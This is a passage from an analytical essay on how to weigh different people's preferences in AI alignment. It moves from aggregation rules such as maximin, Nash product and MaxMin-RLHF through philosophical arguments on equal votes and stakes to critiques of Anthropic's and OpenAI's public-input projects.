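Suppose a third group, C, makes up 1% of users and gets only 1 point from Y, while a fourth answer, W, gives everybody 2. W now wins under maximin, though members of A lose 4 points each and members of B lose 3 so that members of C can gain 1. Y still wins under the Nash product, by 6 × 5 × 1 = 30 to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if Y were worth nothing to C, its product would be zero and W would win under that rule too.

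Floors can have the same effect. In the original 60/40 case, where the only answers were direct and cautious, any lean towards the direct answer leaves the 40 worse off than a coin toss would. A floor that rules this out forces the developer to toss a coin on every prompt, as if each of the 40 had a weight of 1.5. If the split were 99 to 1, the same floor would still require a coin toss, and the one person in the minority would have the weight of 99 people. A developer who calculates these weights might decide to lower the floor or cap the extra weight any one person can receive.

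Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest an opposite limit, a cap on how much average welfare everyone else can lose because the system accommodates one person. When the cap is binding, that person's weight falls relative to other people's. If a developer promises both a floor and a cap, it may be impossible to keep both promises.

An extreme demand can also be false, since a group can gain by appearing worse off than it is. Under maximin with mixing, B gets 5.45 by reporting honestly. If B claimed that Y was worth only 4.5 instead of 5, the developer would use Z more often, which would raise B's true welfare to 5.65 and lower A's to 5.22.

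The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose B consists of 30% of users who get 6 from Y and 10% who get 2, which still averages 5. Another answer, V, gives everyone 4. If the developer recognises only A and B, maximin prefers Y, because the worse-off group gets 5. If the developer splits B into those two parts, maximin prefers V, because Y leaves one of them with 2. MaxMin-RLHF requires the developer to set the number of groups in advance and places every annotator in one, including those who fit none. A large group's average can hide badly served members, but smaller groups have fewer labels each, so a handful of people are more likely to control the result.

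All these calculations also assume that a point means the same for everyone. If the developer recorded B's welfare in units a tenth as large, B's scores would be 0, 50 and 100, and the average would favour Z. Under maximin with mixing, B would appear well off, so the developer would use X 81% of the time, leaving B with less than 1 point on the original scale. The developer could rescale people's ratings, as discussed earlier, but would have to choose how.

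With comparison labels, the zero point is arbitrary too, because only the gaps between scores affect the predictions. MaxMin-RLHF has to identify the group with the lowest reward, which can't be determined from these labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by setting each person's zero at the score for a random choice, but people's scores still lack a common unit.

The Nash product works even when people's scores have no common unit. Multiplying all of B's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so Y still wins. The method also requires a zero point, usually what people would get if they reached no agreement. In the example, zero meant no welfare. If the developer instead measured gains over an existing model that gave A 4 points and B none, a mix of 25% X and 75% Y would give the highest product. A would get 7 points and B 3.75, so a group that already does well under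 the existing model keeps part of its advantage.

### Several models instead of one

A developer can postpone the choice between groups by keeping more than one reward model. In "Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment" (2025), Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira propose learning a collection of reward models that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of responses, the share of models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the direct answer, six out of ten reward models score it higher. The developer needs a good estimate of how people split on each comparison, but doesn't need to know who gave which label or which groups exist.

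A collection of reward models keeps information that a single score loses. In the earlier example with a direct answer, a mixed one and a cautious one, the single reward model wrongly predicted that most people preferred the mixed answer to the direct one. If 55% of the models in a collection rank the answers as the larger group does and 45% rank them as the smaller group does, the collection correctly predicts which answer most people prefer in every pair.

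Matching the proportions on every pair still doesn't show who agrees with whom. Suppose people split 60/40 on a medical prompt and again on a legal one. The same 40% may have been in the minority both times, or the two splits may be unrelated. The proportions are identical in both cases, so a calibrated collection need not contain any model that represents the persistent minority. To find that minority, the developer would have to know which labels came from the same person.

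The developer also has to decide how to use the collection. If it drew one reward model at random for each prompt and gave the answer that model scores highest, it would recreate the lottery between X and Z, with B getting 4 and Y never appearing. The developer can therefore reflect opinion in the right proportions and still miss a compromise that would leave one group better off and nobody worse off.

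If each user can have a different answer, nobody has to compromise. Members of A get X, members of B get Z, and everybody gets 10. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to learn the preferences this requires. One gives each person a separate reward model built on features learned from everyone's labels. The other sorts people into clusters and gives each cluster a model. Larger clusters supply more labels, which makes the estimates more stable, but the model fits each member less closely. With the first method, a newcomer can use the existing shared features and supply only enough labels to estimate how much each feature matters to them.

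Even personal models depend on other people's feedback. Park and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that preferences in the training data vary in every direction the features can represent. If hardly anyone in the data cares about religious language, for example, the shared features may not capture it, and a newcomer who does care could do little to adjust their own model for it.

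Personalisation works best for matters such as tone, length and directness, where one user's choice barely affects anyone else. It can't settle whether a platform's moderation model should remove a comment, because the comment stays up or comes down for everyone. If someone asks for help writing a harsh message to a colleague, a model fitted to the sender's preferences ignores the colleague's. For decisions that need a single model, Park and colleagues aggregate the individual reward models using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. Somebody also has to choose the default for users who have given no feedback and decide which behaviour users may change. People will disagree about those choices too, and the developer can't give each person a different answer.

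## Who should count for how much: the moral arguments

Suppose a platform has 100 users and a model that removes abusive posts. Ten users speak a dialect that the model often mistakes for abuse. Under a strict setting, the model wrongly removes 20% of the dialect speakers' posts and 2% of everyone else's. A lenient setting lowers these rates to 5% and 1% but lets through more real abuse. Each of the other 90 users is 1 point better off with the strict setting, and each dialect speaker is 12 points worse off. If all the users vote for the setting that is better for them, the strict one wins 90 to 10.

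Every vote had the same weight, and personal models can't settle a moderation decision. Whether the ten have a complaint depends on why people should have equal votes and whether this kind of question should be decided by vote at all.

### Equal votes and equal standing

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), bases equal votes on the idea that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. In outline, he argues:

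1. Everyone's interests matter equally.
2. People disagree about what serves those interests, and their judgments tend to favour people like themselves.
3. If some people's judgments had more weight on shared matters, everyone else would have good reason to think that their own interests counted for less.
4. Everyone should therefore have an equal say in shared decisions.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the platform gave its own moderators double votes because it trusted their judgment, users who didn't share that trust could not see this as equal treatment, even if the moderators were wise.

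Christiano holds that a majority has no authority to take away basic liberties, and that its authority weakens when the same minority keeps losing. He also accepts that equal votes suit people with roughly equal stakes, by which he means people who share a "common world", where nearly all of each person's basic interests depend on the same institutions as everyone else's. Their stakes may differ on any one decision but even out over many. The residents of a country may meet that condition, but a hundred people who share only a moderation model probably don't.

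Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, sets aside several common defences of democracy, including that it gives people what they want and that it makes them self-governing. He values democracy because it helps people live together without anyone being another's inferior. Giving some people more opportunity than others to influence decisions that bind everyone creates a kind of hierarchy, which equal opportunity for influence prevents. On this view, being outvoted does not by itself make the ten anyone's inferiors. They would have a complaint if the platform had given them less opportunity than others to influence the decision, or if the strict setting expressed contempt for people who speak as they do.

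Critics reply that elected representatives have far more influence than the people who vote for them, so a real democracy is still a hierarchy. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny answers that citizens' equal say over who holds this power is one of the things that temper it. An AI developer can't give that answer, because users don't elect its staff, who choose which settings to offer and can ignore the result. Weighting the 100 users equally doesn't reduce the larger inequality between them and the staff.

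*Power and Equality* describes a less demanding ideal, in which people can have unequal power and still have equal status, as long as the justification for the unequal power is compatible with their basic equality. Whether unequal weights are acceptable or insulting would then depend on the reason for them.

Other philosophers want more than equal opportunity. In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, Wodak says a forgotten injustice changed his mind about the standard view. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens in Australia had the right to enrol and vote in national elections, but other citizens were legally required to do so. The law gave First Nations citizens the opportunity to participate without ensuring that they did, as it did for everyone else. If influence itself matters, a developer can't meet its duty just by publishing an open invitation to give feedback. It would have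 to find out who hadn't responded and seek them out.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that fairness alone cannot justify voting, because tossing a coin is also fair. Christiano can reply that a coin ignores everybody's judgment, and that people have an interest in their judgment having some effect. Kolodny has a harder time rejecting the coin, because a lottery makes nobody anyone's inferior. Estlund himself argues that voting must also tend to produce better decisions than chance, which raises the question of whose votes do that best.

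### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey make the most direct argument for giving the ten more weight. Like Christiano, they start from the premise that shared institutions must give everyone's interests equal consideration. But an equal vote does that only if a decision matters about equally to everyone. When stakes differ, they say, it is disrespectful to make people submit to "the less concerned". They conclude that power should be proportional to stakes.

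A stake, in their sense, is how much a decision affects how well a person's life goes. Feeling strongly about the decision doesn't by itself give someone a stake. They think this principle explains many existing practices. Towns decide local questions because outsiders have little stake in them, and nobody else votes on what you may believe because only you have a stake in that. Equal votes in national elections are a special case of the principle, since stakes there are roughly equal.

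They also prove a theorem about voting. Let I(x) measure how well off a person is under option x, and let f be a function that gives more importance to gains for people who are worse off. In a vote between x and y, each person's weight is

w = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weights of x's supporters add up to their total gain from x, and the weights of its opponents add up to their total loss. So x wins exactly when it produces the higher sum of f(I). Majorities went in a circle among the 23 voters in the first section, but they can't under this rule, because each winner has a higher sum than the option it beat. The weights must be recalculated for every pair of options, since someone may care a lot about A versus B and very little about B versus C.

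Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a developer who knew everyone's stakes still couldn't pick the best option and skip the vote, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which option they favor. A platform may know that moderation matters more to the dialect speakers without knowing which setting they prefer. They might want the strict setting if they are also the main targets of the abuse that the lenient one lets through.

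In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) agree that people's votes should have more weight the more a decision affects them, but reject giving extra weight to people who are worse off. They argue that setting this extra weight requires choosing a theory of justice before the vote, and justice is one of the main things that voters disagree about. They add that disadvantaged people may use their extra weight to support unjust policies.

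In the rival proposal's formula above, a person's weight is the difference between two outcomes, which is small for someone whom the decision barely affects. One of their criticisms is therefore mistaken. They claim that, under this proposal, two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision affects one of them hugely and the other barely.

### Including everyone affected

Before people's votes can be weighted, somebody has to decide who gets to vote. The platform asked its users, but its decision also affects people whom the posts discuss and people who might join later. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends a very broad rule: a vote should include everyone whom at least one possible decision on some possible agenda would probably affect. Considering only the people affected by the actual decision won't work, because that decision depends on who takes part. Almost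 everyone in the world has some interest in almost any agenda, so Goodin arrives at a worldwide franchise.

That is a very wide group, but Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest in a question will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. They do so only on average. Suppose ten people have a stake in a decision and all want the same thing, while 1,000 others vote at random. The random votes outweigh the ten about 36% of the time. In pooled training data, the same 1,000 people would dilute the ten's unanimous preference to 50.5%. Goodin also concedes that unaffected people are a concern if they don't vote at random, and annotators who have never seen the dialect might well react to it consistently.

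Goodin treats who gets a vote and how much each vote counts as separate questions. In "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter in *Empowering Affected Interests* (Fung and Gray, 2024), he notes that laws affect some citizens much more than others, yet every citizen has an equal vote on all of them. He suggests that larger electorates could work the same way. The people the platform didn't ask could therefore accept his principle and still be outvoted by a wide margin.

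### Who would measure the stakes?

The result on the platform depends on a number that somebody has to estimate.

| How the platform weights votes | Total for strict | Total for lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 90 | 10 |
| By stakes, if each dialect speaker loses 12 points | 90 | 120 |
| By stakes, if each dialect speaker loses 8 points | 90 | 80 |
| By stakes of 8 points, with priority for the worse-off | 4.5 | 7.4 |

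The last row uses the square root for f. It assumes that the other users have 100 points under the strict setting and 99 under the lenient one, while the dialect speakers have 25 and 33. Without priority for the worse-off, the outcome reverses when the dialect speakers' loss exceeds 9 points, so whoever measures that loss has more influence than any voter.

The platform could audit its model and find that the strict setting raises wrongful removals by 15 percentage points for the dialect speakers and by 1 point for everyone else. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how much the 90 gain from seeing less abuse, or how bad a removal is for someone who earns a living by posting. Money is also a poor guide to what people have at stake. If an advertiser claimed to have more at stake than all the users combined, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reject the claim because they measure stakes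 by how people's lives go. Angell and Huseby say that large sums needn't reflect strong interests.

An audit also requires a record of who speaks the dialect. Angell and Huseby admit that collecting such data might intrude on people's privacy, and speakers of a stigmatised dialect have particular reason to worry about who holds the record. Asking people to state their own stakes avoids the need for this record but rewards exaggeration.

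Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggest a different method in "Double Voting" (2014). Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them, much as in quadratic voting, and no official has to estimate anything. Angell and Huseby object that this equalises a resource instead of people's control over their own lives. If job-screening software and voice assistants also misjudge the dialect, its speakers must spread the same voting power over more decisions than everyone else and will have less say over each.

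Turnout sometimes reflects how much people have at stake without anyone having to measure it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a minority of 40% with high stakes, who would lose a simple majority vote if everyone took part but win if enough of the less concerned 60% stay at home. In the earlier example, the 40 cautious contributors may have labelled three times as many prompts as the other 60 because they had more at stake, or equally because they had more free time or needed the money. A developer who left the counts uncorrected would therefore need some evidence about why people took part.

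### More votes for the knowledgeable

John Stuart Mill thought everyone should have a vote, but not an equal one. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a skilled labourer should have two, a foreman perhaps three, and a lawyer or doctor five or six. He reasoned that when people manage something together, each is entitled to a voice, but those with better judgment are entitled to more weight. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he added that poor people should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else.

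Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) makes a different argument, which doesn't rely on wise people deserving more power:

1. It is unjust to impose important decisions on people if those who decide are incompetent or decide carelessly. A defendant could rightly object to a jury that had ignored the evidence.
2. Many voters know very little about what they are voting on, and their decisions bind everyone.
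3. If giving more power to informed voters would produce better results, nobody's right to an equal vote stands in the way.

One scheme he discusses gives everybody a quiz with the ballot and weights votes by score, correcting statistically for the effects of income, race and sex. A developer could already weight annotators' feedback this way.

Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about politics but denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He asks the expert, "what makes you boss?" A patient can agree that a doctor knows best and still refuse treatment. Estlund argues that authority over other people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that people will have reasonable objections to any list of who is wise.

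Estlund also argues that an educated group may share biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good. Suppose the platform's quiz is about online abuse, and the people who pass have mostly studied at universities where nobody speaks the dialect. They may know more about abuse but be worse at recognising harmless posts in it. Brennan's statistical correction would help if the quiz-setters recorded which dialect people speak, but Estlund's point is that some biases will come from traits nobody has thought to record. Brennan replies that uninformed people may harm their own group by voting for policies that don't work. That could justify informing them better, but it doesn't show that other people will look after their interests.

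Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let experts persuade voters but not outvote them. If a linguist explains to all 100 users why the model misreads the dialect, and 50 of the 90 change their minds, the linguist has had a large effect with a single vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make an exception when everyone wants the same thing and differs only in what they know. The exception covers annotators checking a medical fact, but not contributors who have what *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls authority.

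They also accept a minimum level of competence, below which a trustee votes on a person's behalf, as with young children. Above it, everyone's competence counts as equal, partly because publishing a ranking of adults' moral competence would humiliate those near the bottom.

### Extra weight for people excluded in the past

In a 2020 article in *The Nation*, "The Votes of Black Americans Should Count Twice", the law professor Brandon Hasbrouck proposed doubling Black Americans' votes as a form of reparation. The general argument is that past exclusion still affects the institutions that practiced it, so equal votes within them preserve an advantage that some people should never have had, and temporary extra weight for those who were excluded would help to undo it.

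*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) gives an extreme case in which equal weight per living person carries the effects of genocide into a new AI system. Genocide has left fewer Indigenous people alive, so a system that follows the combined values of everyone now living will give too little weight to Indigenous values.

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a population but would have made up 10% if no one had attacked it. Raising its share of the total weight to 10% would require giving each member about 5.4 times the weight of a person outside the group. If the group would have made up only 5%, the figure is about 2.6. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the charge of arbitrariness is hardest to answer here. Someone must also choose which wrongs count, who belongs to each group, and when the extra weight ends. The surviving members may not hold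 the values the dead would have held. Baum lists forced assimilation as another way to manipulate a society's values, and where it has happened, extra weight would partly multiply views the persecutors imposed.

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by looking for present effects of past exclusion. If no dialect speakers labelled the posts that trained the moderation model, the platform can recruit some to relabel them. If dialect speakers have more at stake or lose vote after vote, the arguments about stakes and persistent minorities apply without any appeal to history.

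The difficulty of setting an exact amount isn't by itself a reason to refuse people extra weight as compensation, since courts award damages for injuries that have no exact price. But courts hear both sides and explain their figures, and a multiplier that a developer chooses privately has neither safeguard. If extra weight is ever justified as compensation, it needs a public decision about the amount and an end date.

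### What a vote cannot decide

Baum's broader argument concerns any proposal to give an AI system the combined values of society. Before those values exist as a single thing to follow, a designer has to settle three matters:

- **Standing** is who counts. The platform could ask its users, everyone who reads the posts, or everyone the posts discuss.
- **Measurement** is how to find out what they value. "Should we remove more abuse?" and "Should we remove more of your neighbours' posts?" would get different answers about the same setting.
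- **Aggregation** is how to combine the answers, for example by counting people or by counting groups.

Each choice changes the combined values, so using those values to justify the choices would be circular. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard or an approach that doesn't rely on combining values.

He adds that people can change a society's values by changing who belongs to it. A platform could do this unintentionally. If the strict setting drives away eight of the ten dialect speakers, the next vote will be 90 to 2, and opposition will seem to have faded.

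If a developer starts with a rough rule and lets the people it includes improve it, those people may not want to include others. Democracies have often extended the vote this way, but Goodin's chapter recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were in no hurry to share it with workers. Giving outsiders a way to challenge the rule would be safer than relying on insiders to extend it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues for ongoing institutions in which affected communities can contest how developers set and evaluate a system's objectives. He notes that in predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the model.

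### Fair principles and social roles

In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that people's moral beliefs differ too much for anyone to build the one true morality into AI, and that imposing a contested one would be wrong. He turns to political philosophy for principles that people could accept as fair despite their differences. He considers three ways to find them: looking for principles that different moral traditions already share, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and using democratic methods to combine their views.

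The second method takes some of the advantage away from the 90. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 100 users has a 90% chance of gaining 1 point from the strict setting and a 10% chance of losing 12, so they would lose on average. If the loss were 8 points, the strict setting would be slightly better on average, but a cautious person would still choose the lenient one to avoid the worst outcome. Gabriel's approach removes disputes that come from self-interest, but it may not produce a unique answer, because people who disagree about values can also disagree about how cautious to be.

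Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the idea in "A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims" (2025). They argue that it isn't enough for a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard justifies the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They would align systems with principles produced by a fair process. In such a process, the dialect speakers' claim to be heard and the other users' claim to protection from abuse would need answers that each side could accept, and pointing to the larger group's numbers would be a weak answer.

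One difficulty is that a fair process has to end, and if people still disagree, it may end in a vote. But that vote can be about a general principle instead of a particular setting. Many of the 90 might support a rule that models must make errors at similar rates for all dialects, since they can't be sure the next model will understand theirs.

In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI should be aligned with preferences at all. They argue that preferences don't capture the meaning of the values behind them, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. Adding up preferences has both problems. They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, which the people with a stake in that role would negotiate and agree on. For the mole prompt from the first section, standards for a medical adviser might require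 a plain explanation of the likely cause and a recommendation to get the mole checked, however the annotators were split.

This works best for roles with settled standards. A doctor's duties come from long practice and professional bodies, but nobody has agreed what a general-purpose chatbot owes its users. If the negotiations fail, the developer will probably decide what the system does in the meantime. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that negotiation at least makes people give reasons, which tallying preferences doesn't require.

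### Whether participation is worth its cost

Johannes Himmelreich is more sceptical still in "Against 'Democratizing AI'". Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) summarise his argument and then criticise it in *Beyond Participatory AI*. He argues that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, but is worth these drawbacks when an institution coerces people, has a pervasive effect on their lives, or involves them in a shared system of cooperation. He thinks AI rarely introduces any of these conditions. For example, a court was already coercive before it started using software. He also doubts that democracy is a good remedy for injustice and oppression. He supports public deliberation about AI but rejects the assumption that more participation is always better.

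Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it. They call this a form of coercion. They also argue that a system's effects can't be separated from those of the society around it, because designers build values into the system when they define terms such as "fair". They want representatives of affected groups to have real power, including the power to stop a system from being built, but they don't want everyone to take part in everything.

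Their sense of coercion is so broad that it would also cover electricity and road signs. But they are right that Himmelreich's test gives different results for different systems. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's tone can switch to another, but someone who depends on a dominant platform for work can't easily leave it, and someone whose welfare payments depend on a model can't leave at all. Himmelreich's doubt about democracy as a remedy looks justified in the case of the platform with 100 users, since everyone participated and the vote produced the injustice, if it was one.

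### Better weights or no vote

One way to find out what kind of complaint the ten have is to ask whether they would be satisfied if each had enough votes for them to win, which is just over 9. If so, the dispute is about what kind of equality a vote should achieve. Christiano, Kolodny, Wodak, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey all accept that people's votes should settle many shared questions, but disagree about whether equality means equal ballots, equal opportunity, equal influence, or equal consideration of stakes. Mill and Brennan reject equal votes but still want an election.

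The ten might instead say that nobody should have put their way of speaking to a vote, however large a share of the vote they had. The dispute is then about whether aggregation should decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with the ten, as does anyone who thinks the ten have a right to equally accurate moderation.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope to avoid choosing between votes and rights, because they see a right as the case in which one person has the whole stake. But posts have readers, so the ten dialect speakers never have the whole stake. Suppose the platform grows to 910 users, still with only ten dialect speakers. Each of the 900 others gains 1 point from the strict setting, so they outweigh the ten by 900 to 120, although every wrongful removal is as bad for its author as before. Even if the worse-off were given priority, a large enough majority would outweigh them as long as that priority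 was finite.

A rule that the model may wrongly remove no more than 5% of posts in any dialect would protect the ten equally well on a platform of any size. But if the 5% is also open to dispute, the platform needs a way to choose the figure, and it faces Baum's three choices again, starting with whom to ask.

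## How developers and public consultations have weighted input

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how AI models should behave. Unlike the Inclusive AI experiments, these projects did not set out to give some participants more votes than others. But the companies' staff and research partners chose whom to ask and what to ask, turned the answers into rules, and decided whether to use the rules.

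### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited American adults to write principles for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe how they turned these principles into a constitution and trained a model on it. They believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

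They recruited 1,002 people to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match on race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT at about that time, so the filter may have excluded a large minority of the public.

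Participants used Polis, open-source software that lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes per person. The paper gives 34 per person, which seems to be the average per statement. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything off topic, which left 275 statements. They also removed some requests that were clear but couldn't be carried out through a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

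To choose among the 275, they used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. These clusters are the opinion groups, and for each statement s the score is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …,

with one factor for every group. Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the makers of Polis, the estimate is the number of agreements divided by the number of votes. They suggest adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes, so that a group that hasn't voted yet gets ½. A pass adds a vote but no agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

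Suppose the 60 contributors who like direct answers and the 40 who like cautious ones form two groups and vote on three statements. The scores below leave out the small adjustment.

| Statement | Agree among the 60 | Agree among the 40 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus | Lowest agreement in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer medical questions plainly | 100% | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 50% |
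| Explain the likely cause, then say when to see a doctor | 95% | 65% | 83% | 0.62 | 65% |
| Never discourage anyone from seeing a doctor | 80% | 75% | 78% | 0.60 | 75% |

A count of individual votes ranks the statement about plain answers above the one about never discouraging anyone. Group-aware consensus reverses that order because half of the 40 don't agree with plain answers. Its score is the Nash product from an earlier section, with agreement in place of welfare. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) instead measures consensus by the lowest approval in any group. This maximin rule would also favour the statement about never discouraging anyone.

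Everyone has one vote, but each group supplies one factor however many members it has, so the groups have equal effect. One changed vote moves agreement by 1/60 in the group of 60 and by 1/40 in the group of 40. On a statement that both groups like equally, a member of the smaller group therefore has 1.5 times the influence of a member of the larger one. In a split of 95 to 5, they would have 19 times the influence.

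Anthropic's 1,002 participants formed two groups, which the paper gives as 708 and 386 people. These sizes add up to more than the total, so they may be slightly off, but they imply that each member of the smaller group had about 1.8 times the influence of each member of the larger one.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and thought training was less likely to fail if the new one was about as long as the old. The resulting cut-off was 0.723. Since neither factor can exceed 1, any statement with less than 72.3% agreement in either group failed. All three statements in the table would have failed, including the one with 83% support overall. A majority wasn't enough, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind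 of majority rule. A little over a quarter of the smaller group could block a statement that everyone else supported.

That protection covers only groups the software finds. Suppose ten of the 60 reject a statement that the other 90 people accept. If the ten stay in the larger group, its agreement is 50/60 and the statement passes with a score of 0.83. If the software puts them in their own group, the score is zero. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly depending on how people are grouped. Polis groups people by the main divisions across all the statements, so people with one specific concern, like the dialect speakers in the previous section, may never show up as a group.

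Chance also affected which statements passed. The 275 statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, of which roughly 49 would have come from the smaller group. For a statement with 85% agreement in both groups, sampling error alone could move the score up or down by about 0.1. The median score was 0.70, so many statements must have been close enough to the cut-off for sampling error to affect whether they passed.

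### What the public constitution left open

A rule that rewards agreement selects statements that few people object to. The 75 principles in the public constitution include choosing the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". A statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The Polis makers discuss this general risk, "the danger of engineering false consensus", in their guide to the software. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who offer to save democracy with such tools are also promoting a particular idea of democracy.

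On the mole prompt, both the 60 and the 40 could support two principles that the constitution does contain, being as helpful as possible and being least likely to cause harm. They would still disagree about which should take priority when a helpful answer might falsely reassure someone. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say that future work will need much more human input on them.

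They also gave every principle the same weight, although participants probably cared about some more than others. They merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several people had submitted it. Some repetition remained in the public constitution, where "honest" appears in four principles. Anthropic's own constitution is also repetitive, with "harmless" appearing six times.

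To test the public constitution, the researchers trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Both models were the same size as Claude Instant 1.2, which dates from 2023, so their scores are dated. They did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

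On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so the answers of a model that followed their principles would match their opinions less closely. None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution.

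The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The experiment could have had a larger effect on answers to the mole prompt. Anthropic's constitution included an instruction to avoid giving medical advice, which would have pleased the 40, and the public constitution had no close equivalent.

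### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write principles. In February 2025 the company said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input in future. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) compared participants' views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company's models should behave.

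About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of whom could read English. About a third lived in the United States, which therefore had more than ten times as many participants per head as the rest of the world. Survey reweighting could correct for that, but not for the countries where nobody took part. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, so some supplied four times as many rankings as others.

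For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to cover a range of opinions and had used GPT-4o to generate the fourth. Researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

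An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the ranking model about equally often, or that four fifths of participants agreed with it 90% of the time and the other fifth only 40% of the time. In the second case, the average would hide a persistent minority who disagreed with the Spec on most comparisons. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec. OpenAI admits that earlier training on human preference data probably affected this interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

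The company looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched the disagreements for patterns, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed preferences that the automated method missed, such as wanting a model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

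OpenAI considered only preferences that participants broadly shared, and left disagreements to future research. This is a reasonable start, because shared preferences don't need a rule for settling conflicts. But under this approach a 60/40 split leads to no proposal and the company's existing default stays in place, so participants had the least influence on the most divisive prompts.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally. They adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Staff were less likely to adopt proposals to change higher-ranking rules, and least likely to adopt changes to rules that users and developers can't override. OpenAI published the changes it adopted and those it didn't, but it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

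### CoVal and the fourth root

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that records the reasons behind the same participants' rankings. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria, such as "present arguments for and against". They rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Nobody else saw or rated the criteria a participant added.

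A response's score is the sum of the contributions from all the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest score any response could get. Each criterion contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

Among criteria with the same mean rating, weight grows with the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater. The researchers wanted criteria with more raters to count for more, but with diminishing returns. They don't derive the fourth root from a theory of fair weights.

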